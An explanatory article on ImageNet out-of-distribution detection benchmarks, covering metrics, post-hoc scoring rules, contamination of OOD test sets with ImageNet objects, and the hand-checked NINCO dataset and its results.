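# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for ImageNet and the flaws in how they are scored

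## How out-of-distribution detection is tested on ImageNet

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input lies outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. For an image classifier, this means recognising that a picture shows none of the objects the classifier can name. The classifiers discussed here were trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs that has long been the standard reference for image recognition. They choose among 1,000 classes, such as sea lion, bagel and mushroom, none of which is "something else". They therefore give one of the 1,000 labels, with a probability, even to a photograph of a gramophone, which is not among the classes, or a black frame from a broken camera.

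That probability offers less protection than one might hope. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead for one logit becomes a probability near 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They explicitly tied the problem to AI safety, worrying that a diagnostic model could classify a difficult case with high confidence when it should pass the case to a doctor, and that nobody would learn of the error.

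An OOD detector is a safety measure because it flags inputs that something other than the classifier should handle, though it doesn't improve the classifier's accuracy. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) consider self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where a system that receives an unfamiliar input can fall back on a cautious policy or defer to a person. In less critical settings, it may be enough to give no answer. But Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that leading classifiers such as EVA-02 and ConvNeXt V2 still come without a mechanism for detecting such inputs.

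### What counts as outside

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows at least one object from the 1,000 classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none, not even in the background. For example, a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat outside the 1,000 classes, is ID if there are oranges behind it, because "orange" is one of the classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) states this definition explicitly, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly assumed it.

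Applying the definition requires knowing what the classes mean, and their meanings come from WordNet. WordNet is a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and links them by relations such as "is a kind of". Each ImageNet class is a synset. ImageNet's makers searched the web with variations of a synset's keywords and then had people verify that the images fitted the synset's definition. The larger collection, ImageNet-21K, has 21,843 classes, and ImageNet-1K is a selection from it.

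Some of the roughly 20,000 ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K are unsuitable as sources of OOD images because they overlap with ID classes. No ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another in WordNet, but an ImageNet-21K class can be an ancestor or descendant of an ImageNet-1K class. Other classes overlap without being linked in the hierarchy. For example, "police dog" is neither parent nor child of another dog class, yet its pictures mostly show German shepherds, which are ID. Picking classes by name alone is one reason many supposedly OOD test sets contain ID objects.

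### The test and its two error rates

The test starts with a backbone, a network already trained on ImageNet-1K, such as the convolutional network ResNet-50 or a Vision Transformer (ViT). A scoring rule then converts the backbone's response to an image into a single number, which is higher for images that look in-distribution (ID). The backbone and scoring rule together form the detector. Most rules are "post-hoc", meaning they don't change the trained network.

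Testers take in-distribution (ID) images from the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 labelled photographs kept separate from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark suite covering about 40 detection methods, uses 45,000 of them for testing and reserves the other 5,000 for tuning. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from other collections. The detector gives every image a score, and the tester sets a threshold so that 95% of the ID images score at or above it. The detector accepts any image that scores at or above the threshold as ID and rejects the rest.

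The threshold is set so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of ID images, or 2,250 out of 45,000. The fraction of OOD images it wrongly accepts is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), and lower is better. The OOD images are not used to set the threshold, and FPR95 does not depend on whether the backbone labels accepted images correctly.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a detector produces these scores:

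- Ten ID images: 9.8, 9.1, 8.7, 8.2, 7.9, 7.4, 6.8, 6.1, 5.5, 3.6
- Ten OOD images: 7.0, 5.8, 4.9, 4.2, 3.9, 3.1, 2.6, 2.0, 1.4, 0.7

Accepting nine of the ten ID images would give only 90%, so the threshold has to drop to the lowest ID score, 3.6, to reach 95%. Five of the ten OOD images (7.0, 5.8, 4.9, 4.2 and 3.9) score above it, so FPR95 is 50%.

The other standard measure, AUROC, needs no fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold from high to low raises the shares of ID and OOD images accepted from 0 to 100%. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots one share against the other, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

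The example has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs to compare. The OOD image at 7.0 scores below six ID images, the one at 5.8 below eight, and those at 4.9, 4.2 and 3.9 below nine each. The remaining five score below all ten. So 6 + 8 + 27 + 50 = 91 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 91%. The detector looks rather good by AUROC but poor by the other measure, largely because a single ID image scores low.

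Papers also differ over which group they call "positive". The definition above treats ID images as positive, as does *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. AUROC is the same either way, but FPR95 is not. When OOD images are positive, the threshold has to flag 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that are also flagged. In the example, the detector would have to reject every image scoring 7.0 or lower, including four ID images, so FPR95 would be 40%.

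### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Results depend heavily on what the OOD images look like. Near-OOD images resemble ID ones. For example, a Galápagos fur seal is outside the 1,000 classes but looks much like a sea lion, which is one of them. Far-OOD images are easy to tell from ID ones, as photographs of street scenes would be for a classifier of handwritten digits.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which new subjects are far from all of them, so Zhang and colleagues grouped their test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The harder group, called near-OOD, contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. With a ResNet-50 and the simplest score, which is the classifier's top probability,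 average AUROC was 76.0% on the near group and 85.2% on the far group. Because the sets were grouped by difficulty, this gap can hardly count as independent evidence that visual similarity makes detection hard.

### Scores that read only the logits

Write $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ for its softmax probability. The baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

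$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Its authors knew that the probability is a poor guide to confidence taken by itself. Their point was that it still tends to be lower for OOD images than for ID ones, and a ranking needs no more than that. The max-logit score skips the softmax, and the energy score adds up the evidence for all classes:

$$s_{\text{max-logit}} = \max_c z_c, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c \exp(z_c)$$

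(Many papers define energy with a minus sign, so that lower means ID. The version here keeps "higher means ID" throughout.)

What the softmax throws away is easiest to see with three classes. An image with logits (9, 1, 1) has an MSP of 0.999, and so does an image with logits (4, −4, −4), because only the gaps between logits matter to the softmax. Max-logit separates the two images, 9 against 4, and energy gives almost exactly the same values. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) has a real pair of this kind: softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 for an ID and an OOD image, but energies, in the minus-sign convention, of −11.19 and −7.11. The paper also explains the loss algebraically. Taking logarithms of the MSP formula gives

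$$\log s_{\text{MSP}} = s_{\text{max-logit}} - s_{\text{energy}}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal.

MSP also falls when an image could belong to several similar classes, a problem that grows with the number of classes. If a dog could be either of two similar breeds and the logits are (9, 9, 1), MSP falls to 0.5, although the image is plainly a dog, while max-logit stays at 9 and energy rises slightly to 9.7. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this happens constantly on ImageNet, which has many fine-grained classes, and proposed using max-logit instead. But *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes receive systematically larger logits whatever the image shows, and an energy score includes that bias along with the evidence from the image.

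### Scores that read internal features

The logits are a summary. Just before the final layer, the backbone represents the image as a long vector of numbers, its features $h$, and a score can ask whether that vector lies where the features of training images usually lie. The Mahalanobis score computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how features scatter around those means. It then takes the (squared) distance to the nearest class:

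$$s_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c d_c, \qquad d_c = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where training features rarely vary. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that this score often fails on near-OOD images and proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all training features, ignoring the classes, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance to it:

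$$s_{\text{RMaha}} = -\min_c \,(d_c - d_0), \qquad d_0 = (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0)$$

When an image is unusual in ways unrelated to its class, both distances grow, but the difference between them changes much less. On the near-OOD group with a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 55.4% for the plain version, barely above chance, and 77.0% for the relative version, which uses this difference.

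The plain version does much better on some other backbones. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it worked best with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and that this combination beat every other detector they tried on NINCO. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attribute the inconsistency to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary so much that the Gaussian assumption fails. Scaling every vector to length one improved results consistently across 44 models.

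Three other feature-reading scores come up often:

- k-nearest neighbours (KNN) scales features to length one and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image, typically with k = 1,000 on ImageNet.
- ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of the feature vector falls outside the directions that training features mainly occupy, and enters that amount as the logit of an extra, imaginary class.
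- ReAct cuts unusually large feature values down to a ceiling, recomputes the logits and takes their energy.

Rozumnyi and colleagues sort 21 post-hoc scores into four finer groups: logit-based, activation- or weight-based (ReAct), feature-based (Mahalanobis, KNN) and hybrid (ViM). The most important distinction in practice is whether scores need anything besides the logits, because those that do depend on how a particular backbone arranges its features.

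### From CIFAR to ImageNet

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and made evaluation easier by reusing existing datasets as OOD images. Their image tests used handwritten digits and the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, rather than ImageNet. With scene photographs as the OOD images, MSP already reached an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10.

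That left little room for improvement, and later methods quickly used it up. A year later Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, which softens the softmax and slightly adjusts each image's pixels before scoring it. On one CIFAR-10 network, it cut FPR95 from 33.6% to 3.8% when the out-of-distribution images were scene photographs shrunk to CIFAR size. Zhang and colleagues later left those shrunken images out of their benchmark because the resizing had introduced artefacts that made detection trivial.

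Hendrycks and colleagues argued for using larger images and more classes. On CIFAR-10, max-logit improved on MSP by only 0.14 points of AUROC. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and Textures as the OOD data, it raised AUROC from 80% to 87%, though it scored ten points lower than MSP on one kind of artificial noise.

Later results support the claim that tests on small images are a poor guide to performance on large ones. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, KNN had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all post-hoc scores on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, but on ImageNet-1K it scored 71.1%, five points below plain MSP. ReAct was slightly worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 but beat it by more than eight points on ImageNet's far-OOD group.

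## Where the outside images come from, and how ImageNet objects get into them

Most of the OOD images in ImageNet tests come from collections built for other purposes, such as recognising scenes or identifying plants. Researchers usually picked class names that ImageNet-1K lacks and took the images filed under those names for their test set. Few looked at every photograph, so pictures of hay, zebras and planes, which belong to ImageNet-1K classes, ended up in sets meant to exclude those classes.

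### Sets built from other collections

Early tests involved little selection. Hendrycks and colleagues used random noise, Textures and two scene databases, LSUN and Places365, as outside data for their ImageNet classifier. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, were choosier and put together four sets that many later papers adopted:

- iNaturalist plants: 10,000 random images of 110 plant species, from a collection of 859,000 photographs of plants and animals.
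- Places: 10,000 random images from 50 categories of Places365.
- SUN: 10,000 random images from 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg, of another scene database.
- Textures: all 5,640 images of a collection that illustrates 47 visual patterns, such as "striped" and "bubbly".

Huang and Li picked the plant and scene categories by hand. They knew that SUN shares categories with ImageNet-1K, and they wrote that they had curated all four sets so that no concepts overlapped. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) calls it unclear why they trimmed Places365 when earlier work had used it whole. They probably did so to avoid the same overlap, since ImageNet-1K includes scenes such as "seashore" and "valley" as well as objects. But they left Textures whole, even though one of its patterns is "bubbly" and ImageNet-1K has a class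 "bubble".

Species is much larger, with 700,000 iNaturalist images of 1,316 species. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, its makers chose species missing from ImageNet-21K, which should also exclude them from ImageNet-1K. But ImageNet's classes for living things vary a lot in breadth. "Mushroom" is an ImageNet-1K class, and fungi are the largest of the ten groups in Species. A fungus can therefore be missing from ImageNet by name even though nearly every photograph of it shows a mushroom.

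OpenImage-O is different because people looked at each image. It comes from *ViM* (2022), which also introduced the score of that name. The paper calls selection by class label unreliable and reports that a large portion of the images in the Places and SUN subsets were indistinguishable from ID images. OpenImage-O instead draws on 125,436 Flickr photographs from the OpenImages collection, which was gathered without a list of class names. For each photograph, an ImageNet classifier proposed the ten most likely classes, and labellers saw their names along with the most similar image from each class. They marked the photograph as OOD if it belonged to none of the ten, and could answer "Difficult" if unsure. At least two people judged each photograph independently, and the 17,632 that they agreed were OOD became the test set.

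This procedure can miss ImageNet objects. A small object in the background may not be among the classifier's top ten predictions. And because labellers were asked whether the image belonged to a class, they could reasonably answer no even when an ImageNet object was plainly visible.

OpenImage-O was also meant to be varied, because a set with a single theme can inflate the score of a method that happens to suit it. In the paper's comparison of nine methods on one network, the best AUROC exceeded the average by 10.5 points on Textures, but by only 5.6 points on OpenImage-O.

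### Sets built from the rest of ImageNet

Another source is ImageNet-21K without the 1,000 classes. Its images all went through the same collection process, so a detector is less likely to succeed just by noticing a different style of photograph. To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, removed the ImageNet-1K classes, kept images that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, and picked 2,000 visually clear ones by hand.

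The confidence filter makes the set hard by design, but it also favours leftover images that show an ImageNet object, because a confident classifier is sometimes right. For example, ImageNet-O includes the class "pickle", which overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class "cucumber".

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O for classifiers of 200 selected ImageNet classes, so the manual check had a narrower aim than later users needed. An image of something from the other 800 classes is a valid OOD image for such a classifier, but not when a paper uses the set with all 1,000 classes, as *ViM* does.

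The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) selects classes by calculation. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) starts from a processed version of ImageNet-21K and gives each candidate class $u$ a total distance from the 1,000 ID classes:

$$D(u) = \sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u,c)$$

Here $d(u,c)$ is the length of the path between two classes in the WordNet tree. The authors sorted the candidates by this total and took 1,000 classes close to ImageNet-1K for SSB-hard and 1,000 far from it for SSB-easy. Each set has 50,000 images.

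Summing a candidate's distances to all 1,000 ID classes does little to prevent overlap. Suppose one candidate is one step below an ID class and 14 steps from each of the other 999, for a total of 13,987. Another is ten steps from every ID class, for a total of 10,000. The first candidate ranks as more distant, even though it is a kind of ID class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe three more sets of this sort:

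- 360OpenSet has 15,000 images from the 360 classes that appeared in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not in the 2012 one, whose classes make up ImageNet-1K.
- ImageNet-1K-OOD has 50,000 images from 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet-21K classes.
- COOD consists of ImageNet-21K images that its makers filtered by class.

All three include classes that are plainly ID. 360OpenSet has organ pipes, ImageNet-1K-OOD has king vultures and COOD has oranges, and "organ", "vulture" and "orange" are all ImageNet-1K classes.

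### Categorical and incidental contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which ImageNet objects get into an OOD set, and more recent work such as *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses the same terms. One is categorical contamination, in which a class chosen for the OOD set overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, the Places subset includes "hayfield", "cornfield" and "lagoon", although ImageNet-1K has classes for hay, corn and the seashore.

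Incidental contamination occurs when the class is a reasonable choice but a particular photograph also shows an ImageNet object. For example, a picture labeled "sky" has a plane in it, or a picture of a table knife includes a plate. In Textures, images in the "striped" class often show zebras.

The boundary isn't always clear. Most pictures in "Underwater", another category in the Places subset, show a coral reef or a scuba diver, both ImageNet classes, even though the category is not a kind of either.

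Deleting a class removes categorical contamination, but someone has to look at the images to find the incidental kind. Textures gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. The OpenImage-O paper removed four patterns from Textures that overlap with ImageNet classes: bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled. At 120 images per pattern, these make up 8.5% of the collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 25.6% of the full set and 20.0% of the reduced one. Even if every image of those four patterns was ID, they would account for only about a third of the contamination.

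### Why filtering by class name fails

Removing only the ImageNet-21K classes that are also in ImageNet-1K leaves others that overlap with ImageNet-1K. One is "frozen dessert", which includes the ImageNet-1K class "ice cream". Another is "pastry dough", which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) found in ImageNet-O even though ImageNet-1K has a class "dough". A better filter would also use WordNet to remove the ancestors and descendants of every ImageNet-1K class.

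But WordNet lacks many of the links that such a filter would need. "Police dog" is one example. "Alley cat" has no parent or child among the other cat classes, and "herbivore" is not an ancestor of "cattle", although the herbivore images include cattle. Yang and colleagues considered the hierarchy of living things so inconsistent that they excluded everything under "organism" from their own test set.

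Other classes differ in meaning but look almost the same in photographs, a problem that correcting WordNet would not solve. Violas and violins are almost impossible to tell apart unless they are side by side, so ImageNet's labellers inevitably confused some of them. An aqualung is a breathing apparatus and a scuba diver is a person, but nearly all the photographs in both classes show a diver wearing an aqualung. COOD includes the class "basin", which is technically OOD, but many of the basin pictures could just as well be labelled "lakeside", an ImageNet-1K class.

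Some class names take research to interpret. ImageNet-1K's orangutan class lists several synonyms, including *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean orangutan. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan therefore fits the everyday name but not the scientific one. A northern elephant seal, however, is clearly outside the class "sea lion", partly because it has no external ears.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and challenging OOD set requires checking the images by hand. An automatic filter that could replace this check would have to be a strong OOD detector, so it would already solve the problem the test set is meant to pose. This seems right for difficult images, although a crude filter may be good enough for easy ones such as noise.

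### How many of the images are ID

To measure the contamination, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each set for ImageNet-1K objects. They ignored unclear images, including those that fitted only some of a class's synonyms, which was lenient toward the older sets. Unclear images made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

A sample of 400 leaves some uncertainty about the whole set. If a share $p$ of the sample is ID, the usual 95% margin of error is

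$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400}}$$

For Places, with $p = 0.595$, this gives 4.8 percentage points. The table applies the same formula to every set.

| Test set | Source of the images | Images that are ID | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene database | 59.5% | ±4.8 |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% | ±4.9 |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% | ±4.9 |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% | ±4.8 |
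| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% | ±4.8 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% | ±4.6 |
| 360OpenSet | 2010 ImageNet competition | 26.9% | ±4.3 |
| Textures | Pattern collection | 25.6% | ±4.3 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% | ±3.9 |
| Textures without four patterns | Pattern collection | 20.0% | ±3.9 |
| OpenImage-O | Flickr, via OpenImages | 4.9% | ±2.1 |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% | ±1.5 |

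The margins are approximate. Leaving out unclear images makes the samples slightly smaller than 400, which widens the margin for Places to about 5.0 points. The formula is also less accurate for shares close to zero. The Wilson interval is more suitable there, and it gives a range of 1.4% to 4.5% for the plants. Neither method accounts for mistakes by the people who inspected the images.

The unclear images have little effect on the ID shares. Places had the most, and counting them all as OOD would lower its ID share only from 59.5% to 55.5%.

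The audit's sampling error is too large to tell whether Places is worse than Species, or whether the plants are cleaner than OpenImage-O. But the 11.8-point difference between SSB-easy and SSB-hard is more than three times its standard error. The SSB-easy classes were supposed to be far from ImageNet-1K, yet they contain more ImageNet objects than the closer SSB-hard classes, so distance in WordNet evidently did not keep those objects out.

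The two cleanest sets are OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist plant images. People checked each image in OpenImage-O. The plant images had no such check, but ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, and photographs taken to identify a plant probably leave little room for other objects. However, the plants are not a broad test, and Yang and colleagues criticise iNaturalist, SUN and Textures for covering such specific subjects that they lack the variety of real-world images.

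The older sets remain in use despite the audit. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) describes the Places subset as filtered to eliminate overlap with the ID categories, and all 5,640 Textures images as disjoint from them. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes the Places subset as having a "strong semantic contrast" to ID images, nearly three years after Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in more than half of the images they sampled from it.

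### Whether an object in the background should count

The audit's percentages depend on its strict rule that even a background object from an ImageNet-1K class makes an image ID. One image that Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and it is ID because "pole" is a class. Most people would say it shows a road, so a rule that considered only the main object would make it OOD. That rule would also make the image of a flying fox with oranges behind it OOD.

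It can be reasonable to judge an image by its main object alone. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, and the classifier must choose one, so it is natural to ask whether ImageNet has a label for the main object. If the purpose is to collect examples of new classes, a detector should find the flying fox, whatever is behind it. Yang and colleagues call this purpose new-class detection and define an image as ID or OOD by the class it comes from, not by everything visible in it. But they left out classes whose images people could confuse with ID ones.

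Safety is another argument against the strict rule. A driver needs to notice an unfamiliar object on the road even when familiar cars surround it. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the same paper that proposed max-logit, point out that an image can be anomalous in one region and ordinary everywhere else. They therefore tested whether detectors could mark the anomalous region instead of giving the whole image one score. In one set of driving scenes they assembled, the anomalous regions filled only 0.83% of the image on average. If the surrounding cars and traffic lights are ID objects, such a scene counts as ID under the strict rule, and the test no longer measures whether a detector notices the unfamiliar object.

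For detectors that give one score per image, though, the strict rule is well justified. A classifier that labels the flying fox picture "orange" has correctly named something in it, and counting its confidence as a failure would penalise it for recognising the fruit. People can also disagree about which object is the main one, as in a picture of a diver above a coral reef, but it is usually easier to agree on whether a diver is visible at all.

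A test set built under the strict rule contains only images from OOD classes with no ImageNet object anywhere in them. These images are OOD under either rule, so both sides can accept the set. In an audit, the strict rule counts more images as ID, and some of the 59.5% for Places would be OOD if only the main object mattered. The published table has only one total for each set, so it is impossible to work out how many. Hayfields, mushrooms and zebras would still be ID, because the ImageNet object is usually the main one in those pictures.

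## NINCO, a test set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", so that every image a detector accepts would be a real mistake. The test set contains 5,879 photographs from 64 classes.

### Choosing the classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues began with base classes, each made up of all the pictures filed under one name in an existing collection, or of pictures newly gathered from the web for that name. They took 35 of their 64 classes from Species. That dataset is heavily contaminated, but they could avoid much of the contamination by leaving out species that fall inside an ImageNet class, such as mushrooms.

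The other 29 classes came from a mixture of places:

- Eight from Flickr and other websites, including gramophones and fireworks.
- Seven from Food-101, a collection of photographed dishes.
- Four from Caltech-101, an older object-recognition set, and four from MyNursingHome, a set of indoor objects.
- Three from Places365, two directly from iNaturalist and one (bagpipes) from ImageNet-21K.

The authors looked for classes that were varied and hard rather than sampling at random, because nobody has a list of everything a classifier might be given.

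The next rule excluded any base class that fell under even one keyword of any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It rules out the Sumatran orangutan, which fits an ImageNet class's everyday name but not its scientific one, and admits the northern elephant seal, though that class is not among the final 64. WordNet's definitions, dictionaries, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia settled the doubtful cases. The rule loses some classes that a biologist would call new, but nobody can use a generous reading of a class name to defend a detector that accepts a NINCO image.

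### Checking the images

Few people can keep ImageNet's 1,000 classes in mind, so the authors viewed each photograph alongside the five classes a ViT rated most likely. They removed the photograph if an ImageNet object was even partly visible, or if they could not tell whether one was. They also removed photographs that did not show the OOD class, which are common on iNaturalist because people upload tracks and remains as well as living animals. They generally trusted iNaturalist's species labels, which experts had curated.

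Other dataset makers often hand such checks to paid crowdworkers or students. The authors did the work themselves, which gave them time to research each ambiguous case and, they argue, made their decisions more coherent.

The on-screen guesses could introduce a bias of their own. A person going through thousands of pictures might miss the same small objects that the ViT missed. Any such object left in NINCO would hardly affect that ViT's score, but it could lower the score of a later backbone that recognises it.

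### What cleaning did to the older sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues also published the 2,715 OOD images that remained after they inspected samples from eleven older test sets. Researchers can use these images to compare a detector's scores on the samples before and after cleaning.

Species is the clearest case. Of the 400 images sampled, 228 showed ImageNet objects and 172 did not. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score accepted 198 of the 400 as in-distribution, for an apparent FPR95 of 49.5%. But 170 of those 198 contained ImageNet objects, so only 28 were real errors. (These counts follow from the published percentages.) On the 172 clean images, the FPR95 was 16.3%.

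The general relation is simple. If a share $p$ of the test set is really ID, the detector accepts a share $a$ of those images, and its true error rate on OOD images is $f$, then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

A detector that rejected every OOD image ($f=0$) and accepted 95% of ID images would still get 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%, on Species. The plain Mahalanobis detector got a lower figure only because it rejected a quarter of the images with ImageNet objects.

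Contamination can also hide the difference between two scores. On the Places sample, MSP and Mahalanobis were almost equal with the same ViT, at 59.5% and 58.3%. After cleaning, the figures were 39.9% and 32.0%. The NINCO paper recommends also reporting results on the cleaned subsets when using the original sets. Each subset has fewer than 400 images, so they are better for spotting a distortion of this size than for ranking two similar detectors.

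### The 2023 results

The first evaluation on NINCO combined eleven scores with 26 ImageNet classifiers. Its main metric is the mean FPR95, the average of 64 FPR95 values, one per class, so every class counts equally however many images it has.

Earlier sections did not describe two of the eleven scores, cosine and relative cosine. The cosine score is the highest cosine similarity between an image's feature vector and the mean vector of any class. Relative cosine applies a softmax to those similarities first. The table gives selected results, with the lowest mean FPR95 among the eleven scores for each backbone.

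| Backbone | Extra training data | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Best of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 27.5% (Mahalanobis) |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 51.1% | 62.8% | 37.4% (ReAct) |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 47.2% | 49.6% | 40.5% (ReAct) |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% | 55.7% (max-logit) |
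| ViT-B | CLIP and ImageNet-12K | 87.2% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 40.1% (cosine) |
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.4% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 62.1% (relative cosine) |

MSP was surprisingly hard to beat reliably. Mahalanobis produced the best single result, but it was worse than MSP on 11 of the 26 backbones. Relative Mahalanobis beat MSP on 22 backbones and relative cosine did so on 23, usually by less than Mahalanobis did on its best backbones. On the leading ViT, KNN was almost 11 points worse than MSP. Max-logit improved the mean on that ViT by 14 points, but mainly on the easier classes, and it did about as badly as MSP on the hard ones.

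Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made the classifiers more accurate, and the mean FPR95 of MSP fell roughly in line with the gain in accuracy. Pretraining also seems to have arranged the features in a way that distance-based scores could use. Between the two ViT-B rows without CLIP, which share an architecture, it lowered the mean FPR95 by about 18 points for MSP and by more than 32 for Mahalanobis. With the best score for each backbone, all nine classifiers pretrained only on ImageNet-21K did better than all twelve without extra data. Picking the best of eleven scores after seeing the results makes every backbone look better than it is, but this applies to both groups.

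Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well a classifier detected out-of-distribution images once a better score than MSP was used. Among the twelve classifiers trained without extra data, the best mean FPR95 for each backbone was between about 54% and 64%, with no clear relation to accuracy. The EfficientNet-B7, trained partly on the 300 million images of JFT-300M, was more accurate than the leading ViT, but its best mean FPR95 was twice as high. Classifiers pretrained with CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, were also among the most accurate but were much worse at detection than that ViT.

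Pretraining may have helped because the networks had already been trained on many of the NINCO classes, 55 of which (out of 64) overlap with an ImageNet-21K class. The NINCO paper compares those 55 with the other nine and reports no substantial difference in the benefit of pretraining. With Mahalanobis, pretraining lowered the ViT's mean FPR95 by 34 points on the overlapping classes and 25 points on the others, which would fit this explanation, but for ConvNeXt-B the reductions were 14 and 28 points. Nine classes are too few to rule out an advantage from familiarity.

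### Which classes the detectors missed

The best detector's mean FPR95 is 27.5%, but its results vary widely by class. It accepted no gramophones or sweet peas, and its FPR95 was 5% or lower on more than 20 classes. On some others, it accepted almost every image. The table compares it with ConvNeXt-B, which was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K and uses the same Mahalanobis score.

| NINCO class | Images | FPR95, ViT-B | FPR95, ConvNeXt-B |
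|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 91 | 98% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | 100 | 91% | 87% |
| Donuts | 100 | 84% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | 100 | 73% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 67 | 69% | 75% |
| Cupcakes | 80 | 35% | 11% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 100 | 8% | 92% |
| French fries | 100 | 3% | 82% |
| Gramophone | 56 | 0% | 88% |

The first five classes each have a clearly similar class in ImageNet-1K. The networks confused the fur seals with sea lions, the cat-faced spiders with barn spiders, the donuts with bagels, the quesadillas with burritos and the bolognese with carbonara. External ears distinguish a fur seal from an elephant seal, but sea lions have them too. A person could easily make the two animal mistakes but would be less likely to make the three involving food.

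The last three rows show a different kind of failure, caused by pairing the Mahalanobis score with the ConvNeXt rather than by especially difficult images. The ViT handled French fries and gramophones well, and the same ConvNeXt accepted none of the gramophones when MSP was used instead.

Changing the score was not enough for the fur seal. ViM did best of the eleven scores on the ViT, but it still accepted 76% of the images. To check whether the photographs contain enough detail to tell fur seals from sea lions, Bitterwolf and colleagues used a ViT trained to choose among the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal". It classified 92% of the images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

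A network of this type can therefore distinguish fur seals from sea lions. But the ViT in the check had learned from labelled examples of fur seals, so its success doesn't show that an ImageNet-1K detector could easily do the same. Training on the 1,000 classes does little to make a network separate the two animals, and a post-hoc score can only use distinctions that the network has kept.

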